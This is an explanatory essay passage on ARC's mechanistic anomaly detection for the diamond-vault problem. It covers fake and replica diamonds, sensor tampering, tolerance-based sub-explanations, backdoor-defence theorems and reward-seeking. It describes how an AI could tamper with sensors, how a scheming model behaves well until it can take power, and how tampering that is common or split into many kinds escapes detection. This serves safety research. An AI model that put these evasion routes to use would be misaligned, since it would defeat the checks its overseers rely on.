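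With a replica, the stability step of the explanation fails. The picture normally stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay where they are, but here it does so because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in nearly the same way. The verdict is therefore "abnormal", as any owner would want.

After the swap, though, the fake stays as still as a real diamond would. An hour of footage at thirty frames a second has 107,999 transitions from one frame to the next, and the stability step fails in only one of them. If researchers scored an explanation by the share of transitions it captures, the heist would look almost normal. They therefore have to explain why the diamond looks the same over the whole hour, and that explanation works only if the stability step holds in every transition.

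Suppose next that the robber's replacement is an atom-for-atom replica. Christiano argued that the stability step still does not occur, even though the arrangement of atoms is the same before and after the swap. The arrangement normally persists because the potential well protects it from small disturbances. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because someone had engineered it to. If the robber had chosen to leave a glass bead instead, the well would not have prevented it. The arrangement therefore stayed the same because of the robber's plan, and the test flags the replica as well as the cruder fake.

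This assumes that the predictor represents the swap, which is less certain when the replica is good. A predictor that represents a theft but misses the tape on the lens makes a wrong forecast, which training corrects. A predictor that misses a perfect swap still forecasts the right footage, so training doesn't correct it. It would have to learn about swaps from clumsier robbers, who leave a gap or a scratch. A predictor that never learned about them would simulate an undisturbed diamond, and the verdict would be "normal" even though the diamond had been stolen. ARC would not count this as a failure, since its aim is to extract the model's knowledge, which doesn't include the swap.

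A slow swap is a less clear case, and the verdict on it is doubtful. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues called quickly replacing the diamond with a fake a central example of undetectable robbery, and swapping its atoms one by one for new carbon atoms over many years a non-central one. A person who replaces a single atom only has to bring a carbon atom to the empty site, because the surrounding crystal determines where it will settle. The diamond's own physics therefore accounts for much of why the arrangement persists, and the plan accounts for the rest. Whether the stability step occurs depends on whether it requires the atoms to stay or only the lattice.

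"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a chair in its appendix on "narrow" elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. An AI might describe the world in terms of constantly changing fields and have no use for the concept of a chair. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still answer "yes", since people would explain that the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to answer that nothing had happened to it, even if the swap relied on principles that no person understands. That answer would be just as wrong if someone replaced the chair in tiny pieces during that minute, although people might then argue about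 whether to call it the same chair.

The stability step fails for both chairs, which raises an alarm. People may not want that alarm, since a lookalike chair is still perfectly good to sit on, whereas a lookalike diamond is usually worth very little. But the alarm is correct, because the test is meant for finding out why the chair looks the same.

The test's verdict on the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces its planks over the years until none of the originals remain, depends on the reference distribution. The ship looks the same after decades because people choose new parts that resemble the old ones. If the reference distribution consists of ships filmed for an hour at a time, this is a new reason for looking the same, and the test should flag it. If it consists of working ships filmed for decades, repair with similar parts is the normal reason, and a ship that still looked new without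 ever being repaired would be suspicious. Christiano and colleagues wanted to distinguish the different explanations for why the ship looks the same, and did not much care whether it is the same ship. The test does distinguish them, relative to the reference distribution.

### Whether a perfect copy is good enough

ARC explained its view of copies in most detail using strawberries. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has often discussed getting a very capable AI to put a strawberry on a plate, and Christiano and colleagues considered an AI that does so by making one from scratch. They did not think a solution had to determine whether the result is really a strawberry, because people have never settled which patterns of atoms count. They proposed to keep asking why it has the properties of one. An ordinary strawberry has them because it came from a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed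 of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. For the manufactured strawberry, the best explanation in human terms may be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something people cannot understand happened.

*Finding gliders in the game of life* describes this in terms of the correlation between redness, a green stem, seeds and a certain flavour. A predictor that simulates physics predicts this correlation partly because of its beliefs about how the world starts out, which include supermarkets full of objects with all of these properties. The explanation also relies on objects usually keeping their properties over time, and on those properties giving rise to what people see and taste. For a predictor that covers longer periods, the explanation must also include seeds and genomes. The Alignment Research Center used this account to work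 through five cases in which something new arrives on the plate.

- A lab in New Jersey makes an imitation that looks and tastes right. This is not a strawberry, because the observations do not come from a strawberry's physical properties. The verdict requires observations strict enough that very few imitations in the reference data would pass.
- A machine copies a strawberry atom by atom. The physical properties are all present, but they occur together because of the machine, which could have copied some of them and left out others. This is not a strawberry either.
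- Someone sequences a strawberry's genome, synthesises an identical one, grows the plant and picks the fruit. The same genes act through the same biology, but what brought those genes together was the sequencing and synthesis. The verdict is again "not a strawberry".
- A robot picks a strawberry in a field. This one counts, though if no robot has done so before, the test needs a way to accept honest outcomes that arise unusually.
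- A robot picks a strawberry, which is smashed on the way and carefully rebuilt. It probably doesn't count, because its properties survived through the rebuilding and not through the usual tendency of undisturbed objects to keep them. Ideally, ARC thought, the rebuilt strawberry would count if and only if the smashed one would have, and that is for people to decide when they define the observations.

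Christiano wrote in the Alignment Research Center's post that rejecting the atomic replica first looked like a bug but later seemed "exactly the right behavior". His main argument is an analogy. An AI asked to take a person from one place to another should not kill them and instantly create a perfect copy at the destination, even if the AI's more enlightened view is that the person's atoms are always changing and have no fixed identity anyway. Christiano had also stopped believing that "a configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry" was the right thing to look for inside a model. The better target is whatever makes strawberry properties go together in the model, such as strawberries' shared evolutionary history, which an atomic copy does not preserve.

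The analogy won't persuade people who think a person *is* the information their body carries. On their view, a perfect copy is good enough. The traveller arrives with every memory and habit intact, and nobody has died. The fruit from the synthesised genome doesn't seem to have much wrong with it either, and most people would probably eat it without hesitation.

A more practical defence of rejecting all copies does not depend on theories of identity. An object that persists in the normal way keeps even the properties that nobody has thought to check, while a copier keeps only what it was built to keep, as the Alignment Research Center noted in the case of the strawberry. To accept perfect copies and reject poor ones, the test would need a standard for how similar a copy must be, and someone would have to state that standard in the predictor's own terms. The normal-reason test was meant to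 avoid this translation problem. Rejecting all copies also does little harm as long as the AI can find another plan, which it usually can for a task like getting a person across town.

Rejecting copies becomes a problem when a copy is all that anyone can have, for example if the last strawberry plant has died and only its sequenced genome survives. People who want copies could then add approved ones to the reference data. ARC suggests the same remedy for gliders that come from a glider gun, which is to give the test examples of them and accept only explanations that also cover those examples. In the vault, however, adding approved atom-for-atom copies to the reference data would make copying part of the normal reason, so a robber's perfect replica may pass as well.

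### Actors, poisoners and tiny machines

Xu told Filan that the diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. Some of the diamond cases apply directly to people. If someone kidnaps the people in the room and replaces them with lookalike automata, the stability step fails at the moment of the swap, as it does with a fake diamond. Filan suggested a version in which an AI builds humanoid robots and writes the notes itself saying that people like what it is doing. Xu agreed that the test should catch this kind of case.

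Actors are a harder case. If strangers replace the original people, the test can flag the swap. But if someone instead trains the original people to look happy, nobody has left the room, light from their bodies reaches a working camera, and the record reaches the dataset. All four steps occur, so the test wrongly returns "normal". A better test would have to start from a richer pattern, including how people talk, eat and behave over days, and find that people normally behave this way because they are doing well. Even then, people in ordinary footage sometimes smile when they are miserable, so a perfectly clean reference distribution is hard to imagine here.

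The normal reason for a pattern can be sound even when people's own theory of it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagined overseers who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. When ten guests at a party fall ill, the overseers blame miasma. The AI should agree that miasma was present, because "miasma" is their name for something real behind the pattern. If a bioterrorist gets hold of the guest list and poisons everyone on it, the overseers see the same pattern and blame miasma again, but the AI should now disagree. In the test, the normal reason fails at the step where infection spreads among people in the same place, because these guests fell ill together from being on the same list.

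This case suits the normal-reason test fairly well, because the test looks for the reason in the predictor and doesn't need a translation of "miasma". Christiano and colleagues were still cautious about the case, because the human concept of miasma is too poor to support many unambiguous statements. They would not have accepted an example about miasma as proof that a method fails.

Christiano and colleagues did not expect a solution to flag one kind of interference. Suppose tiny machines have got into Bob's brain. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines make him say "7" by influencing the electric field in a neuron. People don't expect an explanation of "7" beyond randomness, and Christiano and colleagues accepted "randomness" as an answer. They treated unknown facts about the chemistry of the machines like unknown facts about the chemistry of neurons.

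If Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people can explain his answer by saying that he learned it and is being honest. That explanation corresponds to some mechanism of recall in Bob's brain, even if nobody knows how it works. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes "Paris", the usual explanation is false, and a solution should detect this.

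The choice of pattern explains the difference. Bob consistently names *some* number from 1 to 10, and the normal reason still holds because he heard the question, understood it and answered. His choice of 7 is not a pattern, so it has no normal reason that could fail. By contrast, Bob answers "Paris" every time, and the normal reason for that pattern can fail.

An attacker could exploit this, because machines that only nudge choices that look random could still change what a person values over several years. Christiano and colleagues proposed a different method for this problem. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong. But the viewer could have seen many other advertisements that they would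 have considered just as good beforehand, and after almost all of them they would think a world of paperclips is a bad outcome. An AI could compare these possible futures and distrust the odd one out without detecting any manipulation. Christiano and colleagues expected serious complications in making this precise.

| Case | Step that fails | Verdict | Do people want this verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
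| Stored recording replaces the camera's data | Record | Abnormal | Yes, even if the diamond is still there |
| Photodetectors fail | Detection | Abnormal | Yes |
| Moving picture in front of the lens | Light | Abnormal | Yes |
| Fake swapped in between two frames | Stability | Abnormal | Yes |
| Atom-for-atom replica | Stability, which came from a plan | Abnormal | Disputed |
| Atoms replaced one by one over years | Stability, in part | Unclear | A borderline case |
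| Chair replaced by a lookalike | Stability | Abnormal | Yes, if they ask why it looks the same |
| Ship rebuilt plank by plank | Stability, unless repair is normal | Depends on the reference data | They want to know the reason, whatever they call the ship |
| Poisoning mistaken for miasma | Spread of infection | Abnormal | Yes |
| Imitation strawberry from a lab | Physical properties of a strawberry | Abnormal | Yes |
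| Strawberry grown from a synthesised genome | Normal origin of the genes | Abnormal | Disputed |
| People replaced by automata | Stability | Abnormal | Yes |
| Original people trained to act happy | None of the four | Normal, unless the pattern includes behaviour | No |
| Tiny machines make Bob say "7" | None that people have a model of | Normal | ARC accepts it |
| Tiny machine makes Bob say "Paris" | Recall | Abnormal | Yes |

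### Stealing the diamond for the normal reason

Christiano thought it might be fundamentally impossible for a robber to steal the diamond while the camera still shows it undisturbed for the normal reason. The fake and the replica support this claim, as does every way of tampering with the sensors. The claim is most likely to fail for thefts in which the robber leaves the diamond alone.

A robber might load the entire vault onto a barge, with the pedestal, the camera and a transmitter still running. The diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, the same light enters the same lens, and the record reaches the dataset by radio, so all four steps occur even though the robber has the diamond. Another robber might dig a tunnel during the hour that the predictor covers and take the diamond a minute after that hour ends. A third might make a copy, forge evidence that the stone in the vault is the copy,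 and sell the real copy as the original. The owner's diamond would stay in the vault but lose most of its value.

Christiano's reply to examples of this sort was that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define that action as "not stealing the diamond". The definition works for the tunnel, since nobody has stolen anything by the end of the hour. It also works for the fraud if the owner asked only for the stone to be safe. It does not work for the barge, because few owners would agree that nobody has stolen the diamond, even though it is still in the vault as the owner asked.

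An owner could deal with the barge by adding more to the pattern, such as readings from a satellite positioning receiver on the roof. A robber who moved the vault would then have to falsify those readings, which would change the reason they stay constant. The remaining claim is that a robber cannot interfere with anything the normal reason relies on and still have that reason hold, which is close to being true by definition. Whether the normal reason relies on the things the owner cares about is still an open question, and it has to be checked for each pattern. Christiano made a similar point when he said that realistic situations in which people appear to be safe matter in the end, rather than the semantics of stealing.

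### Coarser and finer reasons

Most of these verdicts depend on how much detail the normal reason contains. If the reason is only that something that looks like a diamond is in front of a working camera, a spliced recording and a dead photodetector still fail, but the fake, the replica and the photograph on the lens all pass. Those three fail if the reason also requires the same atoms to keep their arrangement. If it also included the ceiling lamps and the fact that nobody comes in, a guard who changed a bulb would set off the alarm.

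The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found the same sensitivity in its Game of Life example, where two sensors fire 100 steps apart when a glider travels between them. Suppose a glider gets through only because machinery ahead of it clears away debris. If the pattern is that both sensors fire, the normal reason includes a clear path, and this path was clear for an unusual reason. If the pattern is that they fire exactly 100 steps apart, the glider's speed explains the gap, and its speed was normal. This glider is therefore more likely to count as having the normal reason under the second pattern. Another glider hits a piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers when it hits a second piece. ARC thought it would probably not count, unless such recoveries were common enough in the reference data to account for a noticeable share of the pattern.

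A related choice is how much of the causal chain to test. Xu wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be there "for any reason". The owner does not care whether the AI kept the diamond safe by building a wall or by winning a game of chess, as long as the link between diamond and camera is normal. In the same conversation with Filan, Xu counted paying someone to smuggle in a fake diamond as an abnormal way of getting a diamond on camera. These two aims can conflict. If the tested part of the chain starts with the object on the pedestal, a fake passes because the swap happened earlier. If it starts an hour before, with the original diamond, the fake fails, but so might an honest defence in which the AI briefly moved the diamond out of a robber's reach. Xu said a more complicated method might specify more precisely what counts as a diamond.

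Some explanations are too coarse to distinguish real observations from tampered ones. Filan suggested the example that the sensors showed a diamond because the AI wanted them to. This explains all the sensors at once, but it is equally true of a well-guarded diamond and a hacked camera. Xu answered that a mechanism has to be more detailed, because wanting a result doesn't imply that a particular action will bring it about. The explanation still has to include how the action affected each sensor. Xu also admitted to finding this area confusing. An explanation could also be too specific, if it included everything that never varied in the reference data. If all of those data came from before 2023, an observation dated 2024 would count as abnormal for that reason alone.

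The right level of detail lies somewhere between these. Xu's example was a model that has learned to add. If it uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen, nothing abnormal has happened. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, questions whether a suitable level always exists. Its example is a schemer like Christiano's paperclip-seeking model, which behaves well only until it can take power. If the usual reason for the model's behavior is defined narrowly, the test raises many false alarms in new situations, but if it is defined broadly, the test misses the betrayal, which happens for the usual reason because the AI was always doing whatever would gain it power.

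The prospects are somewhat better for diamonds, because the fake and the undisturbed stone differ at a level of detail that a good predictor has to represent anyway. People also choose only the pattern, the reference data and how much of the pattern an explanation must account for, and don't have to write the description themselves. The rest depends on how the predictor computes its forecast. A predictor that treats the diamond as a basic object might represent the replica as a second object and flag it without modeling individual atoms. A predictor that records only whether something diamond-like is on the pedestal would represent a quick swap as no change, and the owner would get a verdict of "normal".

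## Rare tampering in the reference data

The verdicts on fakes, replicas and taped lenses relied on a reference distribution with no tampering in it. An owner can't confirm this by checking that the diamond was really there in every recording in her reference set, because the recordings are only a sample. If tampering produced one in 500 of the safe-looking cases in the distribution, a set of 500 recordings would still have a 37% chance of containing no tampered cases.

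Christiano pointed out that a clean sample does not keep tampering out of the explanation, because a predictor that has learned how cameras can fail still gives tampering some small probability. When a prediction arises from a hacked camera, the tampering part of the explanation accounts for each step, so the method labels the prediction normal.

The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a version of the test that could run into this difficulty. This version finds one explanation of why a model does well on the reference data and identifies which features of the model's activations the explanation uses. It then tries to predict the model's result on the new input from those features alone, and raises an alarm if they are not enough. If one of the features represents tampering, the features may well be enough to predict the result on a tampered input, so the test would raise no alarm.

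A more specific pattern would reduce the problem but not remove it. In the Game of Life example, scientists look for gliders travelling between two sensors. The Alignment Research Center noted that the game could contain a machine that exists just to convince the scientists that a glider had passed. If the sensors are also part of the game, such a machine accounts for a vanishingly small part of the correlation between them, however carefully the scientists describe what they saw.

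### Leaving out a small part of the explanation

Christiano's remedy needs a weaker assumption than a perfectly clean distribution. The owner must prepare her data carefully enough to put a limit on how much of the pattern the bad mechanisms produce together, but she doesn't have to know which mechanisms are bad. She then chooses a tolerance, ε, above that limit.

Suppose N separate mechanisms produce the pattern, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. A sub-explanation keeps only some of these mechanisms. Christiano calls it "plausibly good" if the probabilities it keeps add up to at least (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N). As far as the owner can tell, any plausibly good sub-explanation might be the complete list of honest mechanisms.

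When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, an algorithm looks for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the forecast. The plan's score is the fraction of the forecast that this sub-explanation accounts for. If the score is 1, every plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for the whole forecast. If it is 0, at least one accounts for none of it, and the owner should choose another plan.

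The true list of honest mechanisms is always among the candidates, because the bad mechanisms produce at most ε of the pattern. So if every candidate accounts for a forecast, the honest mechanisms do too. If the forecast is due to tampering, the honest list doesn't account for it, and the score is 0. The owner doesn't need to know which candidate is the true list. However, some of the other candidates leave out honest mechanisms, which causes false alarms.

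In the interview with Filan, Xu illustrated the score with a simple example. Suppose a camera and a scale each malfunction occasionally, and both malfunction at once in about one case in a thousand. An explanation that assumes they never malfunction together loses about a thousandth of its score on the reference data, but all of its score in a case where they do. Xu thought a difference this large should make people suspicious.

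The same reasoning applies to a model that considers betraying its operators. In the comments on Christiano's post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning might be part of the normal reason, for instance if the model had read about the test. Christiano replied with the example of a model that decides whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and always chooses the truth in the reference data. A full explanation has to include this decision, but a sub-explanation can replace it with its average value, "tell the truth", and explain the reference data equally well. If the model later decides to lie, this sub-explanation doesn't account for the lie, so the test raises an alarm.

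### Three mechanisms and three tolerances

In an example vault, three separate mechanisms can lead a model to predict a diamond. Nobody disturbs the diamond in 90% of these cases, a defence stops a robber in 9.8%, and someone tampers with the sensors in 0.2%. Keeping or leaving out each mechanism gives eight combinations, and the tolerance determines which are plausibly good.

| Tolerance ε | Plausibly good sub-explanations, with their shares | Undisturbed | Robber stopped | Tampering |
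|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | All three (1.000) | Passes | Passes | Passes: a miss |
| 0.005 | All three (1.000); undisturbed and stopped (0.998) | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| 0.1 | All three (1.000); undisturbed and stopped (0.998); undisturbed and tampering (0.902); undisturbed alone (0.900) | Passes | Flagged: a false alarm | Flagged |

If the owner allows a loss of only 0.001, she has underestimated the tampering. Leaving it out would lose 0.002 of the pattern, so every plausibly good sub-explanation has to include it. If she allows 0.005, one candidate leaves out tampering and none leaves out either honest mechanism, so all three verdicts are correct.

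At 0.1, one candidate list includes tampering but omits the defence. A person would reject that list at once, but the test only has information about how common each mechanism is, not about which ones are honest. With this list, the test flags a tenth of the safe-looking cases in the reference distribution, and 49 of every 50 alarms are false.

Any tolerance from 0.002 up to just under 0.098 gives the right verdicts here. The range is wide because the rarer honest mechanism is 49 times as common as tampering. If tampering were more common than the defence, no tolerance could flag tampering and pass the defence.

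### Why the share decides the verdict

The example follows a general rule. A mechanism's share is its probability divided by the total probability of the pattern. If the mechanisms are separate, the test flags a case due to one mechanism exactly when that mechanism's share is at most ε.

To see why, suppose the share is at most ε. The sub-explanation that leaves out only this mechanism still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern, so it is plausibly good. It does not account for the new case, so the case scores 0. If the share is greater than ε, any sub-explanation without the mechanism accounts for less than 1 − ε of the pattern, so it isn't plausibly good. Every plausibly good sub-explanation then includes the mechanism, and the case scores 1.

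Forty mechanisms have more than a trillion possible sub-explanations, but the rule requires looking up only the share of the one mechanism behind the new case.

The choice of pattern matters because it changes how much of the pattern each cause accounts for. In the Alignment Research Center's glider example, the scientists' threshold of 99.9% leaves a tolerance of 0.1%. Coincidences make up about 1% of the joint sensor pattern, ten times the tolerance, so they would pass as gliders if the test used that pattern. They account for none of the correlation between the sensors. In one version of the example, gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation, and the other 0.01% comes from acorns, small patterns that expand until they happen to set off both sensors. The acorns' share is a tenth of the tolerance, so the test always flags them.

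When a case has several causes, its score is 1 minus the largest part of the forecast that a sub-explanation can lose by leaving out mechanisms whose shares total at most ε. Suppose that taping the lens and weighting the pressure plate each have a share of 0.002, and that when a robber does both, each accounts for half of the forecast. If ε is 0.003, a sub-explanation can leave out only one of them, so the score is 0.5, but if ε is 0.005, it can leave out both and the score drops to 0. This is a good reason to set ε above the total share of bad mechanisms, even though a lower value would catch each one when it occurs alone.

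All of this takes the shares as given, but in practice they would be estimates from a heuristic argument. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu showed in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) that such estimates can go badly wrong if someone selects the arguments. For example, if each term in a long sum is either 1 or −1, someone who reveals only negative terms can drive the estimate far below the true value, even though every term they reveal is correct. Letting an opponent reply with other terms does not always fix this. An untrusted source of explanations might therefore make tampering look more common than ε, and the test would accept it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hope that this problem affects only badly behaved quantities.

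### A billion kinds of object permanence

Christiano gave an extreme example of false alarms. Suppose ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important mechanisms produce the pattern, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. In a new case, the diamond looks safe because of type 79927168. This mechanism's share is one in a billion, which is no more than ε, so the test can't distinguish it from tampering. The same is true of every other type, so the test can flag every honest case.

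The number of mechanisms matters as much as the tolerance. Each mechanism that the test flags has a share of at most ε, so N mechanisms can produce false alarms in at most Nε of the safe-looking cases. This limit is 1.5% for three mechanisms and a tolerance of 0.005, but 100% for a billion mechanisms and a tolerance of one in a billion. In the comments, Christiano said that one step of the plan that could fail was bounding the number of sub-explanations so that the test works without false alarms.

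One of the post's two remedies is to make ε small enough, which in this example means below one in a billion. The owner would also need to be confident that tampering is even rarer.

The other remedy is to ask the AI for a distribution over plans that more closely matches the normal distribution over reasons for the diamond to look safe. Christiano did not spell out how this would work, but one way could be for the AI to propose a large collection of plans and for the owner to score the whole collection before choosing one at random. If the plans rely on the billion types about equally often, leaving out one type loses a billionth of the collection's good forecasts, and the score stays close to 1. If 1% of the plans rely on one kind of tampering, leaving that out loses 1%, which is ten million times as much. The drawback is that the AI can't pick the single plan it rates highest, since that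 plan would depend on one mechanism or a few.

Christiano called these false alarms mild and manageable. He worried much more about honest outcomes that arise in new ways, and he sketched a two-sensor version of the rule to handle them.

Xu was also optimistic about cases from the same distribution as the reference data. Xu told Filan that an overseer with a million clean cases could flag every mechanism absent from them and expect a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because anything much more common would already have appeared. Someone would inspect each alarm and add the mechanism to the approved list if it was honest. The one-in-a-million estimate is reasonable for any one mechanism, but a million cases can show at most a million of the billion types, so at least 99.9% of new cases would involve a type that nobody had approved.

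Whether real predictors are like this depends partly on what counts as one mechanism. Any one way for a glider to recover from hitting debris is probably too rare to pass, but the Alignment Research Center noted that the recoveries might pass together if there were a systematic reason why gliders survive many kinds of crash. Similarly, a billion types of object permanence might have a common cause. An explanation that included that cause would have one large share instead of a billion tiny ones.

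### A theorem about rare exceptions

The closest formal result concerns backdoors. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function that outputs 0 or 1, and is then given a random input, the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that gives the opposite output on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which.

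Even with unlimited computing power, the defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which these functions can produce every possible combination of answers. In the proof, the attacker uses a strategy much like Christiano's extreme example. The attacker takes d equally likely inputs with unrelated answers and changes one answer, whose original value can't be inferred from the others.

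The paper also proves that a rule very close to the tolerance rule works for decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The leaves are therefore separate mechanisms, and if all inputs are equally likely, a leaf ten checks down receives one input in 1,024. The defence flags an input if its leaf is too deep. This rarely causes false alarms, because the proof limits the number of leaves, so few inputs can end up in very deep ones. The defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but it relies on the tree's list of leaves, and a neural network doesn't come with such a list.

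### Dividing an explanation in arbitrary ways

Without such a list, someone has to decide which divisions of an explanation are allowed. If any division is allowed, the test flags everything.

Suppose eight pixels in the vault's footage contain random noise, and each is equally likely to be slightly too bright or slightly too dark. Let X be the event that the eight pixels have exactly the combination they have tonight, which has a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.004. We can split the explanation "nobody disturbs the diamond" into "X happens and nobody disturbs the diamond" and "X doesn't happen and nobody disturbs the diamond". At a tolerance of 0.005, a sub-explanation may leave out the first part. The remaining part accounts for more than 99.5% of the pattern but doesn't cover tonight, so the test raises an alarm even though nobody disturbed the diamond.

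The same trick works on any night, since someone can choose X after seeing the footage. Lowering the tolerance to one in a billion barely helps, because thirty noisy pixels are enough. The Alignment Research Center described this problem for an arbitrary event X, such as one cell of the grid being on and another off. Ordinary logic doesn't rule out these divisions. A person can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the second proof never uses X.

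Christiano therefore wanted choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that is free to label each case good or bad. Such a classifier can always exclude the new case.

One proposed answer is to prefer the simplest argument that accounts for most of the pattern. An exception for eight noisy pixels makes an argument longer and explains nothing, so the simplest argument would not contain it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* tentatively proposes measuring an explanation's quality as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the pattern, minus the explanation's length.

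In the three-mechanism vault, suppose a thousand independent reference cases all show a diamond, and count both quantities in bits. An argument that leaves out tampering gives each case a probability of 0.998 and loses about 3 bits over the thousand cases. Any description of tampering will be longer than that, so the best argument by this measure leaves it out. Leaving out the stopped robber as well would lose about 149 more bits, so the defence stays in if its description is shorter than that. But with a million reference cases, leaving out tampering would lose almost 2,900 bits, so the best argument might include it, and more data would then make the test worse. The paper calls this exact formula unreasonable, because some steps of an argument are more surprising than others and length doesn't reflect this.

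The Alignment Research Center initially hoped to favour honest reporters by preferring simple arguments. It still thought this worked better than the alternatives, but did not think it always worked, and stopped focusing on it.

ARC preferred to restrict how explanations can be divided, and suggested two ways to do so. The first is to change what it means to capture a case. If an argument assumes that X doesn't happen but never uses this assumption, its remaining steps can still occur on a night when X does happen. The argument would then count as capturing that night, and the alarm would disappear. The second is to find a single explanation of the reference data and consider only subsets of it. Eight noisy pixels have nothing to do with why diamonds stay put, so the explanation shouldn't include them, and no subset of it could make an exception for them.

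ARC called both ideas plausible but didn't give an algorithm for either. The second is closer to the procedure in Christiano's post, which picks mechanisms from one explanation. In the comments, Christiano said ARC had some ways of defining subsets of a heuristic argument. He also left open searching over all explanations, if a better definition of "explanation" could prevent the false alarms.

A restriction can also be so strict that the test misses real exceptions. Thomas Read found an example, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues include in their paper on backdoors. In it, a formula with n switches outputs 1 when the last two are both on. A backdoor makes it also output 1 when every switch except the last is on. With 30 switches, a random input triggers the backdoor about once in a billion times.

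When the altered formula is written out plainly, it has a separate part for the backdoor that almost never turns on, so a test could easily leave that part out. But Read rewrote the formula as a nested chain of simple gates that computes the same thing. Every gate in the chain receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A test that looks for rare inputs at single gates therefore finds nothing unusual when the backdoor operates.

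The paper suggests rewriting such a formula before testing it, which would make the rare part visible again. For neural networks, the equivalent would be finding an explanation that separates the exception even though the network's own parts do not. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues hoped for more defences that examine how a function computes its answer, but acknowledged that few exist.

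## Common or unnoticed tampering in the reference data

Setting the tolerance ε above the share of tampering works only while tampering is rarer than the honest mechanisms that the owner wants to keep. Suppose instead that it is fairly common. In a second example vault, nobody disturbs the diamond in 90% of the cases where the predictor forecasts one, a defence stops a robber in 2%, and someone tampers with the sensors in 8%. The test flags a mechanism exactly when its share is at most ε, which gives these verdicts:

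| Tolerance ε | Undisturbed | Robber stopped | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Passes | Passes | Passes: a miss |
| 0.02 to just under 0.08 | Passes | Flagged: a false alarm | Passes: a miss |
| 0.08 to just under 0.90 | Passes | Flagged: a false alarm | Flagged |
| 0.90 or more | Flagged: a false alarm | Flagged: a false alarm | Flagged |

No row is correct in every case, because any ε large enough to flag tampering also flags the defence. Christiano does not work through this case in his post, but the result follows directly from the rule.

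The range from 0.02 to 0.08 is the most dangerous. An owner who thinks that at most 5% of her data is tampered might set ε to 0.05. The test then flags only honest defences and accepts every tampered case. When a robber is certain to come, the diamond will not stay undisturbed by luck, so she has to choose between plans that stop the robber and plans that tamper with the sensors. The test rejects every plan that stops the robber, which leaves her worse off than if she had no test.

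At 0.08 the test is at least safe, and four out of five alarms on the reference data are correct. But it never accepts a defence, so she can rely on it only when nobody tries to steal anything.

If tampering is the main cause of the observations in the reference data, the test treats it as the normal reason for them. Suppose the company that installed the cameras left a demonstration recording running, and the recording supplies the picture in 88% of cases. The live camera shows an undisturbed diamond in 10% and a successful defence in 2%. For any ε from 0.10 to just under 0.88, the test passes the recording and flags every real picture, so repairing the system would set off the alarm.

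If the tampering comes in eighty unrelated kinds with a share of 0.1% each, a tolerance of 0.005 flags each kind and still accepts the defence at 2%, but the owner loses her guarantee that the complete list of honest mechanisms is always one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. That list accounts for only 92% of the pattern, and the tolerance requires 99.5%. A robber can take advantage of this by combining methods. A plan that relies equally on ten kinds of tampering scores 0.5, because a sub-explanation can leave out only five of them. The eighty kinds may also have a common cause, such as an AI that tampers whenever it can, and an explanation might then treat them as one mechanism with a share of 8%.

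Someone has to inspect accepted cases as well as alarms, because the tampered cases are among those that raised no alarm. With ε at 0.05, about 8.2% of accepted cases are tampered, so a random check of fifty would almost certainly include at least one, though the inspector would still have to recognise it.

### Three ways for reference data to go wrong

The simplest problem is tampering that the people labelling the data missed. For example, a robber splices a recording into the camera's feed, and the labellers see a diamond and put the footage in the trusted set. The remedy is to find and remove such cases. Xu told Filan that a clean set was an assumption, and was willing to argue about whether it was reasonable.

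Even when every label is correct, the predictor can assign some probability to tampering that never happened. For example, nobody may have touched the cameras in this vault, but the predictor has learned from other vaults that 3% of steady diamonds are fakes or recordings, so tampering makes up 3% of the explanation. Rechecking the labels won't help, so the owner has to lower the probability the predictor gives to tampering. She might post a guard beside every camera and include the guard in the predictor's input, or train the predictor further on nights from this vault.

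In the remaining case, the same mechanism produces both good and bad outcomes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes two standard examples. In one, a game-playing agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. If the coin is somewhere else, the agent still runs to the right, for the same reason as before. In the other, a program that diagnosed pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

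Instead of "run to the right", a more capable model might follow "produce what the overseer will approve" or "do what serves my goal now". That mechanism would then account for nearly 100% of its good behaviour, so no useful tolerance could exclude it. The data may contain no tampering, and the predictor may predict none.

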